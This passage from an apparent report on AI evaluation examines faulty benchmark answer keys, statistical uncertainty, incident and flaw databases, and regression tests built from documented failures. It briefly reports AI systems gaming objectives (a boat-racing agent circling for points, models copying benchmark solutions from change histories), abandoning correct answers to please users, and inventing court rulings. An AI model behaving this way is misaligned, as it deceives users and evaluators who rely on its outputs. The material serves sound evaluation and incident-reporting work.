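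The models kept the same order after the revision, apart from a broken tie. All seven scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole, which suggests that these questions were relatively easy and may have passed the screening only because their answer keys were wrong. Alternatively, the models' own answers may have influenced the corrections, since Zhai and colleagues used those answers as evidence.

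Wrong answer keys had also made models look more overconfident than they were. On the revised questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on the exam's measure.

### Audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem in FrontierMath, which did not come from an open contest. Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20 problems in a random subsample that received a second review.

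That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

If the earlier reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error, they caught only about one in eight. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer can easily miss a flaw when following a written solution. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised all the scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

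OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, covered only 138 of the 500 programming tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the marking tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task is to change a program that draws diagrams of software. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

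If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because tests can also accept bad solutions, which is more likely in tasks that o3 passed.

Flawed tasks can also reward models that have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, the model recalled a parameter, apparently from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

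OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how a program screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews covered the flagged tasks:

- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
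- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody checked the other 445 tasks as closely, so any faults the program missed there would raise that figure.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model must have passed some of the broken 30% of tasks. Some of those tasks are too lenient because their tests cover only part of the requested feature and accept an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

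| Test | What the auditors checked | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 29% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by program, then 286 flagged tasks by agents and engineers | About 30% of all tasks |

These rates don't show how many of the errors come from keeping only questions that models fail, because the auditors chose their samples differently and used different definitions of an error. FrontierMath's high rate suggests that difficulty matters too, since few people are able to check such hard questions.

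### How to find faulty questions

The most reliable check is to have a second expert solve each question without seeing the answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and the second expert answers 80% of the questions correctly and never makes the same mistake as the writer. The two answers will then differ on 240 questions, including all 50 with a wrong key. At five hours per question, the expert would spend 5,000 hours solving them all, and somebody would then have to settle the 240 disputes. Real experts share some misconceptions, so a few wrong keys would still get through.

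Having experts read the question together with its answer is cheaper, but they miss more flaws. Three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers had to form their own view before reading the AI analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it.

Epoch AI also has an error bounty, which rewards people who report mistakes in FrontierMath. The staked disputes in evidence markets would serve a similar purpose, but challengers would risk their own money.

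Reviewers can use strong models to find suspicious answer keys with little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. The researchers reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions they reviewed were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

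The evidence that a key is wrong is stronger if the models all give the same alternative answer. Five models that guess independently among four wrong options would all choose the same one only 0.4% of the time. But models trained on similar text can share a misconception. They can also repeat a wrong key that was in their training data, which hides the error.

Statistical screening looks for unusual patterns across many models. For each question, Truong and colleagues measure how closely models' results on it correlate with their results on each of the other questions. A low or negative average correlation is a warning sign, like the negative discrimination described earlier. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each.

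On the benchmark where this method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Checking questions at random would find far fewer. An earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four. The calculation that flags questions takes about a minute once the models' answers are available.

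The 84% is the share of flags that were correct, not the share of errors the method found. Even if all 50 flags on GSM8K had been correct, they could have covered only 57% of the 88 known errors. However, the experts found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed.

Some of the flaws would be hard to predict. In a Thai exam, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral for seven as the one for three, which removed the correct option. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better.

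Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. New and difficult tests rarely have results from that many models. For example, a public collection from the Stanford AIMS Lab has question-level results for Humanity's Last Exam from only 19 models, with 61% of the entries missing. The method also can't assess a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary between models.

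A model judge can review the questions before the experts do. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with their answer keys and several models' answers. Of the questions it called invalid, 98% were. But about 28 of the roughly 30 invalid questions had a marking problem, such as a program that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", and only about one had a wrong key. The result is therefore good evidence that models can spot bad marking but weak evidence that they can spot wrong keys, especially on questions harder than school mathematics.

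### Dropping questions after seeing the results

Correcting faulty questions can legitimately change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after a revision. But a test-maker who looks at the results before making corrections can also change the ranking by accident.

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. B will then correctly answer about 24 of the 40 questions that A got wrong. Reviewers examine only those 40 and drop 10 as ambiguous, including 6 that B answered correctly. A now has 60 out of 90, or 67%, and B has 54 out of 90, or 60%. If the reviewers had examined the other 60 questions just as strictly, they might have dropped 15 of those too.

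Dropping only the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would create the same problem. OpenAI found them in a sample of o3's failures, so removing them would favour o3 and probably models with similar weaknesses. OpenAI avoided the problem by no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

Dropping questions that every model fails widens the gaps between the models' scores without changing their ranking. If two models answer 60 and 50 of 100 questions correctly and the test-maker drops 20 that neither solved, their scores become 75% and 62.5%. The test may also lose sound questions that could have distinguished between models in the next generation.

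Truong and colleagues let experts make the final decision on which questions to remove, because automatically removing those with unusual patterns would also remove sound questions that need a different skill from the rest of the test.

Test-makers can reduce these biases by writing the rules for removing questions before they see any scores and applying them to every question, as Epoch AI's full review of FrontierMath allowed. If a full review costs too much, they can also review a random sample of the questions that the models answered correctly. They should also hide the models' names from reviewers and publish the scores from before and after the changes.

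### Sampling error

Even with perfect keys, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. With 2,500 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point.

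On the 41 private problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 scored 75%. The standard errors are about 5 and 7 points. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of about 8 points for the difference. The 13-point lead is therefore only about one and a half standard errors, and could plausibly be luck.

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Two models that take the same test can be compared more precisely:

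SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly, and c is the number that only the second does. Suppose the models answer 56 and 50 of 100 questions correctly. If their scores are treated as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 7 points. If b is 8 and c is 2, comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error to 3.1 points. Readers can make this comparison only if the test-maker publishes results for each question.

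In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Adding questions doesn't correct for wrong answer keys. If 30% of the keys are wrong and no model's answer matches them, models that would score 90% and 80% on a sound test will score 63% and 56%. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and represent the task. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones, as in the forecasting tests.

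### Human baselines

A score of 22% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same questions. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with people.

Whether a model outperforms people on a test can depend heavily on how the test-maker counts the human score. In a competition that Epoch AI held on a small part of FrontierMath, the average human team solved 19% of the problems, while o4-mini solved 22%. But the human score rises to 35% if it counts every problem that at least one team solved, and those problems include all the ones o4-mini solved.

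Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* cautions that the problems people were given did not represent the full benchmark, and suggests that a human baseline of 30% to 50% would be more informative. A useful report therefore states who took the test, how long they had, what tools they could use and whether their answers were combined.

### Private questions and replacements

Keeping questions private reduces contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from finding errors. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its 2,500 questions were public. Epoch AI publishes only twelve FrontierMath problems, so only Epoch AI and the people it gives access to can check the rest. Test-makers can reduce this problem by letting outside auditors see the questions in confidence and by publishing questions after replacing them.

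A private set can also show whether the public one has leaked. Suppose a test-maker splits 1,000 questions at random into two equal sets, and a model later scores 60% on the public set and 45% on the private one. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. The model was probably trained on the public questions or tuned on similar material.

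Bean and colleagues recommend setting aside some questions in this way. They also recommend including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find test files and remove them from training data, but only if they search for it.

Private questions eventually leak or become too easy, and replacing them makes scores harder to compare. If model A scored 70% on the old questions and model B scores 65% on the new ones, B may still be better. Testing A on the new questions would allow a direct comparison, as would keeping some of the old questions in the new test. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI retested a selection of earlier models. Retesting is possible only while the older models remain available.

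### Whether the score supports the claim

A test can have correct answer keys and plenty of questions and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score supports the claims people base on it. A high score on GSM8K is good evidence that a model can solve school mathematics problems, but weaker evidence that it reasons well in general. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can fail them because of weaknesses that have little to do with reasoning.

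Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

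Reused questions can have hidden limits. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these questions may not show how well it handles larger numbers.

Test-makers can partly check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to give related results. Discriminant validity requires the pattern of correlations to distinguish that ability from others. If scores on a new contract-law test correlated at 0.9 with general knowledge and only 0.5 with other legal tests, the test would probably be measuring general knowledge more than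 legal skill.

A test made of questions that models fail may not show which model is best at everyday work. If a law firm buys 100 clauses on which leading models disagree, the scores show which model handles those clauses best. To compare the models on everyday work, the firm could have lawyers check the models' reviews of a random sample of its own contracts, without telling them which model wrote each review.

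## How failure catalogues collect and verify their records

A failure catalogue contains only mistakes that someone has noticed, so it is not a random sample of a model's work. Some catalogues collect news reports of harm, some collect prompts that make a model fail, and others collect technical reports for developers. Their editors therefore check different things before accepting a record.

### Incidents, reproducible failures and flaw reports

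Models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present made-up information as fact. A catalogue can record an invented court ruling in three ways:

- An incident is an event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. In 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, who had cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up. They were representing a client with an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions, has an entry on the case.
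- A reproducible failure is a prompt or task together with the wrong output. Someone could ask a model for rulings on airlines' liability for injuries, receive an invented one, and save the question and the answer.
- A flaw report tells a developer about a systematic weakness. It might give the share of legal questions on which a product invents a ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools look up real documents before answering.

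The Avianca case shows that a hallucination had consequences, but not how to reproduce it, since Charlotin's entry names the tool only as ChatGPT, without a version. Other people can use a saved prompt to try to reproduce a mistake, but the prompt isn't evidence that anyone has relied on such an answer. Magesh and colleagues measured the hallucination rate for the products and questions they tested, but not how many invented rulings reached a court.

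### What a useful record contains

Someone who wants to check a failure and judge how much it matters needs the following information:

| Field | Example for an invented ruling | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The product's name and the exact version of the model | Another version may behave differently |
| Date | The day the model gave the answer | Helps identify the version if the product doesn't show it |
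| Full input and output | The whole conversation, including uploaded files | An earlier message may have caused the mistake |
| Settings | Whether web search was on, and how much randomness the model used | The same prompt can give different answers under other settings |
| Number of attempts | 7 failures in 20 tries | Separates common failures from rare ones |
| Evidence | A search of court records that finds no such case | Shows that the output was wrong |
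| Severity | A lawyer noticed it in a draft, or filed it in court | Helps developers decide what to fix first |

Atherton and McGregor point out in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) that a product can change considerably while keeping its name. A system named in 2022 may have little in common with one of the same name in 2026.

Contributors can easily leave the number of attempts out of a failure record. Someone who tried a prompt 50 times and submitted only the single failure would leave the same record as someone who tried once. If a model invents a ruling in 7 of 20 tries, its true failure rate for that prompt is probably between 15% and 59%. One failure in one try is consistent with almost any rate above 2.5%.

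How often a failure occurs also affects whether a developer can confirm a report. If a failure happens on 5% of tries, a developer who repeats the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 45 tries for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. According to *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), investigators also have to look beyond code to data and behaviour, because weaknesses in AI systems often come from the training data or the design of the model.

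Rating an incident's severity is partly a matter of judgement. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that when editors tried using a language model to classify incidents, its severity ratings sometimes differed widely from people's.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects publicly documented cases of harm and near harm. It held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Atherton and McGregor's guide, updated on 1 October 2026, describes how a case gets in:

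1. Someone submits a source, such as a news article or court filing, with its full text, author and date.
2. An editor searches the database for the same event. If it is already there, the editor adds the source to the existing incident.
3. If the event is new, the editor checks that it was a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that it did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the essential facts.
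4. The editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the organisation or person who used the system, those it harmed, and the system itself.

Editors decide whether AI helped cause the harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, if a company collects employees' data to train a model and the data leak through faulty access controls, the leak does not qualify because no AI system caused it.

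An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. A made-up citation is normally not an incident if a lawyer removes it from a private draft, but it is if it appears in a court filing. The database therefore excludes most failures that would make good test items, including those researchers find in benchmarks.

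Useful reports that didn't meet these rules had piled up by 2022. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate category, "issues", for risks that had not yet led to a harmful event. They also introduced "variants", because some systems produce many similar incidents. Under the current rules, a variant is a new event that involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. If two lawyers filed invented citations but one never named the tool that produced them, editors would usually link the two incidents without calling either a variant.

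A later stage of the same event doesn't count as a new incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice goes into the existing record. Editors normally date an incident to the event itself, and use the date of a lawsuit only if they cannot establish when the harm happened.

The editors don't independently determine whether each allegation is true. They use words such as "reportedly" for disputed claims, and state a violation as fact only if a court or regulator has found one. If later reporting casts doubt on whether AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the incident or remove it. These checks help keep a record consistent with its sources, but the record can still be wrong if the sources are wrong.

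Classifying incidents by type of harm takes extra work. In 2024, only 214 incidents had been classified under a detailed scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now has a language model classify the database's reports. The initiative says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting study. Even good agreement on categories would not make up for incidents that nobody submitted.

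### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects incidents from the news automatically. Its monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
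2. One language model, GPT-4o mini, removes groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If an event started out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and severity, using three articles from different outlets.
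5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with the new event.

The OECD says in one place that its monitor collects around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it collects an average of 30. Either rate would add thousands of entries a year. At 30 a day, the monitor would collect more in a month than the AI Incident Database had in total by 2024.

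Filtering this many events requires a very low error rate. If 10 of the 1,000 daily events qualify and the models wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, about half of the entries will not qualify. The article check in step 3 should catch some of these mistakes, though models of the same family make both decisions. The OECD says it does not independently verify what the articles report. It is developing a form for direct submissions.

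AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection. It also covers public disputes and automated systems that may not count as AI, so its total is not a count of harmful events.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, is closer to a software security catalogue. AVID distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence of a failure, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. It sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. For invented rulings, these could look as follows:

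| Type of report | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | One or a handful of samples | A model invents a ruling in one conversation |
| Advisory | A qualitative assessment of several incidents | Five law firms describe the same problem |
| Measurement | Data and a numerical measure | The model invents rulings in 40 of 200 answers |
| Detection | A measurement that exceeds a threshold or passes a statistical test | The 20% rate exceeds a limit of 5% |

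"Issue" here means a failure that somebody has observed, whereas in the AI Incident Database it means a risk that hasn't yet led to a harmful event. Anyone who combines the two databases has to convert the labels first.

In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar describes a relaunch that added 277 reports. The database now covers general-purpose AI, including the applications and programming tools around the models. Some of the new reports come from published security notices or automated scans of models, and others from people who noticed a failure. One entry concerns a missing permission check in an application, an ordinary software fault that provides little evidence about any model's abilities.

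AVID has paused adding vulnerabilities because the field has no agreed definition of one. The pause avoids premature claims that a failure is systematic, but leaves readers to work out which reports describe the same weakness. It also lets users apply different classification schemes to the same evidence, so a security team and a policy team don't need separate databases.

Submitters found the long form tiresome, so AVID added software that reads a web page and drafts a report. The software can only fill in what the page contains, so if a blog post omits how many times its author tried a prompt, someone still has to ask the author.

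### Court cases, games and small archives

A catalogue with a narrow subject can use a stricter test for inclusion. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Judges can check whether a cited ruling exists, so the evidence for the error itself is usually strong.

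The database had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to Willison's post *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

The records contain much less information about which model failed. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers and found a named tool in only 117, or 20%. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model. That doesn't show that ChatGPT is less reliable than other tools, since lawyers may simply have used it most. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction.

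Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal goal without achieving the intended result. In one example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game scored points by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

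Krakovna started the list in April 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from earlier collections, and people soon contributed 20 more through an online form. She put the examples in a common format and checked whether each one fitted the definition of specification gaming, since not every surprising solution does. Collecting and maintaining the first 50 took her about ten hours.

A long list makes it harder to dismiss each case as a loophole the designer should have closed. But people remember and submit entertaining examples more readily than dull ones, and the list omits systems that pursued their goals as intended.

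Small public archives collect errors from everyday use. MaskLLM, for example, accepts hallucinations, reasoning failures and cases where a model abandons a correct answer to please the user. It publishes its entries as a dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Each entry must include a reproducible prompt, the model's response and the type of failure. These requirements make an entry much closer to a test item than a news report is, but someone who runs the prompt with different settings may still get a correct answer.

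### From complaints to a confirmed weakness

Developers can rarely identify a systematic failure from a single complaint. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera and colleagues had users describe in their own words how or why a model had failed. Their software, Deblinder, helps developers group and visualise hundreds or thousands of these descriptions, then form and test hypotheses about the underlying weaknesses.

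The test matters because a large group of complaints may only reflect what people use the model for. Suppose 60 of 300 complaints about an image-description program concern restaurant menus. The developer collects 200 new pictures of menus and 200 other pictures. If the program gets 30% of the menus wrong and 10% of the other pictures, it is worse at describing menus. If it gets 10% of both wrong, users probably photograph a lot of menus.

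Cabrera and colleagues also interviewed ten AI practitioners and watched them use Deblinder. This is useful evidence that developers can work with such reports, but ten people are too few to show how many weaknesses the method would find or miss in practice.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and paid a bounty to participants who showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards.

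Under such a rule, how much a failure counts depends on what the developer has already disclosed. If the developer warns in the documentation that a model often invents rulings, a report of another invented ruling adds little, but if the developer recommends the model for legal research, a report that it invents a ruling in one answer out of five would be a strong reason to change the documentation. The panel doesn't have to argue over every odd answer, but a developer could reduce the number of valid reports by promising very little.

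The panel also had a conflict of interest because its members were judging criticism of their own institute's model. McGregor and colleagues present the exercise as a case study with lessons for reporting and staffing. No second panel judged the same reports independently, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the decisions were fair.

### Getting a flaw report to every developer

A flaw in one model often affects others, but the person who finds it may report it to only one company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a disclosure process modelled on software security. It has three parts:

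- Researchers would submit standardised reports and follow agreed rules about how they test systems.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, with legal protection for people who investigate in good faith.
- A coordinating system would pass each report to all the developers and other organisations it concerns.

Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had incident reporting systems. In late 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* noted that incident reporting for AI was not yet widely used.

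A group that includes Longpre has since built part of the proposed system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (1 July 2026). They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that these collected different information and used incompatible categories. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

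Everyone who submits a report through FLARE-AI gives six pieces of information, and may have to give up to 30, depending on earlier answers. They don't have to decide in advance whether they have found a vulnerability or an incident. The software suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should receive the report, and the submitter makes the final choice. It also produces a machine-readable version of the report, so AVID and the AI Incident Database wouldn't have to copy everything by hand.

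When the form launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, although staff from Anthropic and Google had been consulted during its development. Otherwise, submitters could download their report and a list of suggested recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the form connects to a platform that the university's CERT Coordination Center already uses for software flaws. Experts there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

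That review is important because a form can require evidence without showing that it is sound. An unchecked report sent to a dozen developers could also lead a dozen teams to investigate the same mistake. FLARE-AI helps distribute reports to developers, but it doesn't by itself oblige them to respond or protect researchers from lawsuits.

### What the catalogues miss

News-based catalogues include only incidents that journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations or from routine administrative decisions is easier to miss. If a catalogue lists no incidents from a country, the reason may be that none of its editors read that country's newspapers.

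Suppose people use product A 100 million times and product B 2 million times, and each causes 100 harmful failures. Because A is famous, journalists report 20 of its failures and only 2 of B's. The catalogue then has ten times as many records for A, although B fails 50 times as often per use.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some get a growing share of attention, some get a shrinking share, and others get attention intermittently. Rising coverage of a theme can reflect more harm, more interest from journalists, or both.

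Rules about duplicates also affect totals. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A chatbot error that leads to a lawsuit after a month and a settlement after a year could therefore count as three events, while the AI Incident Database would normally keep it as one incident with several sources.

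Incident counts can differ widely between the two databases, even on a single subject. Researchers looking for harm to workers found 600 incidents in the OECD's monitor but could assemble only 57 from the AI Incident Database. The difference reflects how each database finds and labels incidents, as well as how the researchers searched.

The number of incidents for a past year can change because editors add old incidents when they learn of them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that its figures may differ from the latest ones for this reason. Merging two names for the same company can also raise that company's total without any new incident.

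Comparing two catalogues can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one has 400 incidents from a certain year and another has 300, with 60 in both. The second contains 15% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is 300 divided by 0.15, or 2,000, and 1,360 are in neither catalogue. But this assumes that the catalogues collect incidents independently. Two catalogues that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low.

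Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without a count of all uses. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by October. The number may have risen because models invented more rulings, because more lawyers used models, or because judges and opposing lawyers started checking citations more carefully. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI each year and check a random sample of them, including filings that no court had questioned.

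## How documented failures are reused and why they go out of date

Developers can't get a failure rate from a failure catalogue, but they can test each new version of a model on the catalogue's examples. When an old failure no longer appears, they may have fixed the weakness behind it. The failure may also be absent by chance, or because they changed a setting or trained the model on just that example.

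### CheckList

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at how it works inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach to language models. (The study of statistics exams in an earlier section has the same main title but is unrelated.) Their method, CheckList, tests one ability at a time, such as understanding negation. It has three kinds of test, which they tried on models that rate texts as positive, negative or neutral:

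- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. For example, the model should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. A tweet about an airline should get the same rating if it mentions Denver instead of San Jose.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

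A template can turn one failure into hundreds of test cases. "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun. With four negations, five verbs and ten nouns, a program can generate 200 sentences and measure how often the model gets them wrong. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

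Microsoft's team already added examples to its tests after fixing bugs, including bugs customers had found. It still discovered many bugs that were new to it in a five-hour session with CheckList. In a separate experiment, six people who used CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for six people without them.

### A viral question as a regression test

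In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a different team from the one behind BenchBuilder, built a systematic test around this failure. Their work illustrates most of the steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. Opper AI, a company, asked 53 models the question repeatedly, and only five answered correctly across the trials.
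2. Find the cause. Li and colleagues suspected that the short distance outweighed the unstated need to bring the car, so they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of seven open models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences followed a similar curve when the destination was a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted that curve.
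3. Write variants that keep the cause and change the details, such as whether to walk to a tyre shop 80 metres away to replace a flat tyre. A car wash 5 kilometres away would be a poor variant, because these models would say "drive" for the wrong reason.
4. Set a marking rule. In the final test, the model chose between two labelled options and a program read its choice.
5. Add similar cases with the opposite answer. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.
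6. Rerun the test on each version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which developers rerun whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it searches change.

The marking rule can easily go wrong in step 4 if a model judge applies it. When Li and colleagues gave a judge a note about the hidden requirement, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the requirement didn't apply. When the judge was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program on all 480 responses.

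Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, including those in bug trackers and support requests. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Each task also needs a known solution that passes, to show that the task is possible and the marking works.

Without step 5, a model that always recommended driving would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, they replace a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the edit reversed the preferred answer. They then calculated

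selectivity = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and p₀ is how often it does so when it doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always says "drive" scores 0.

| | Requirement applies (p₁) | Requirement removed (p₀) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
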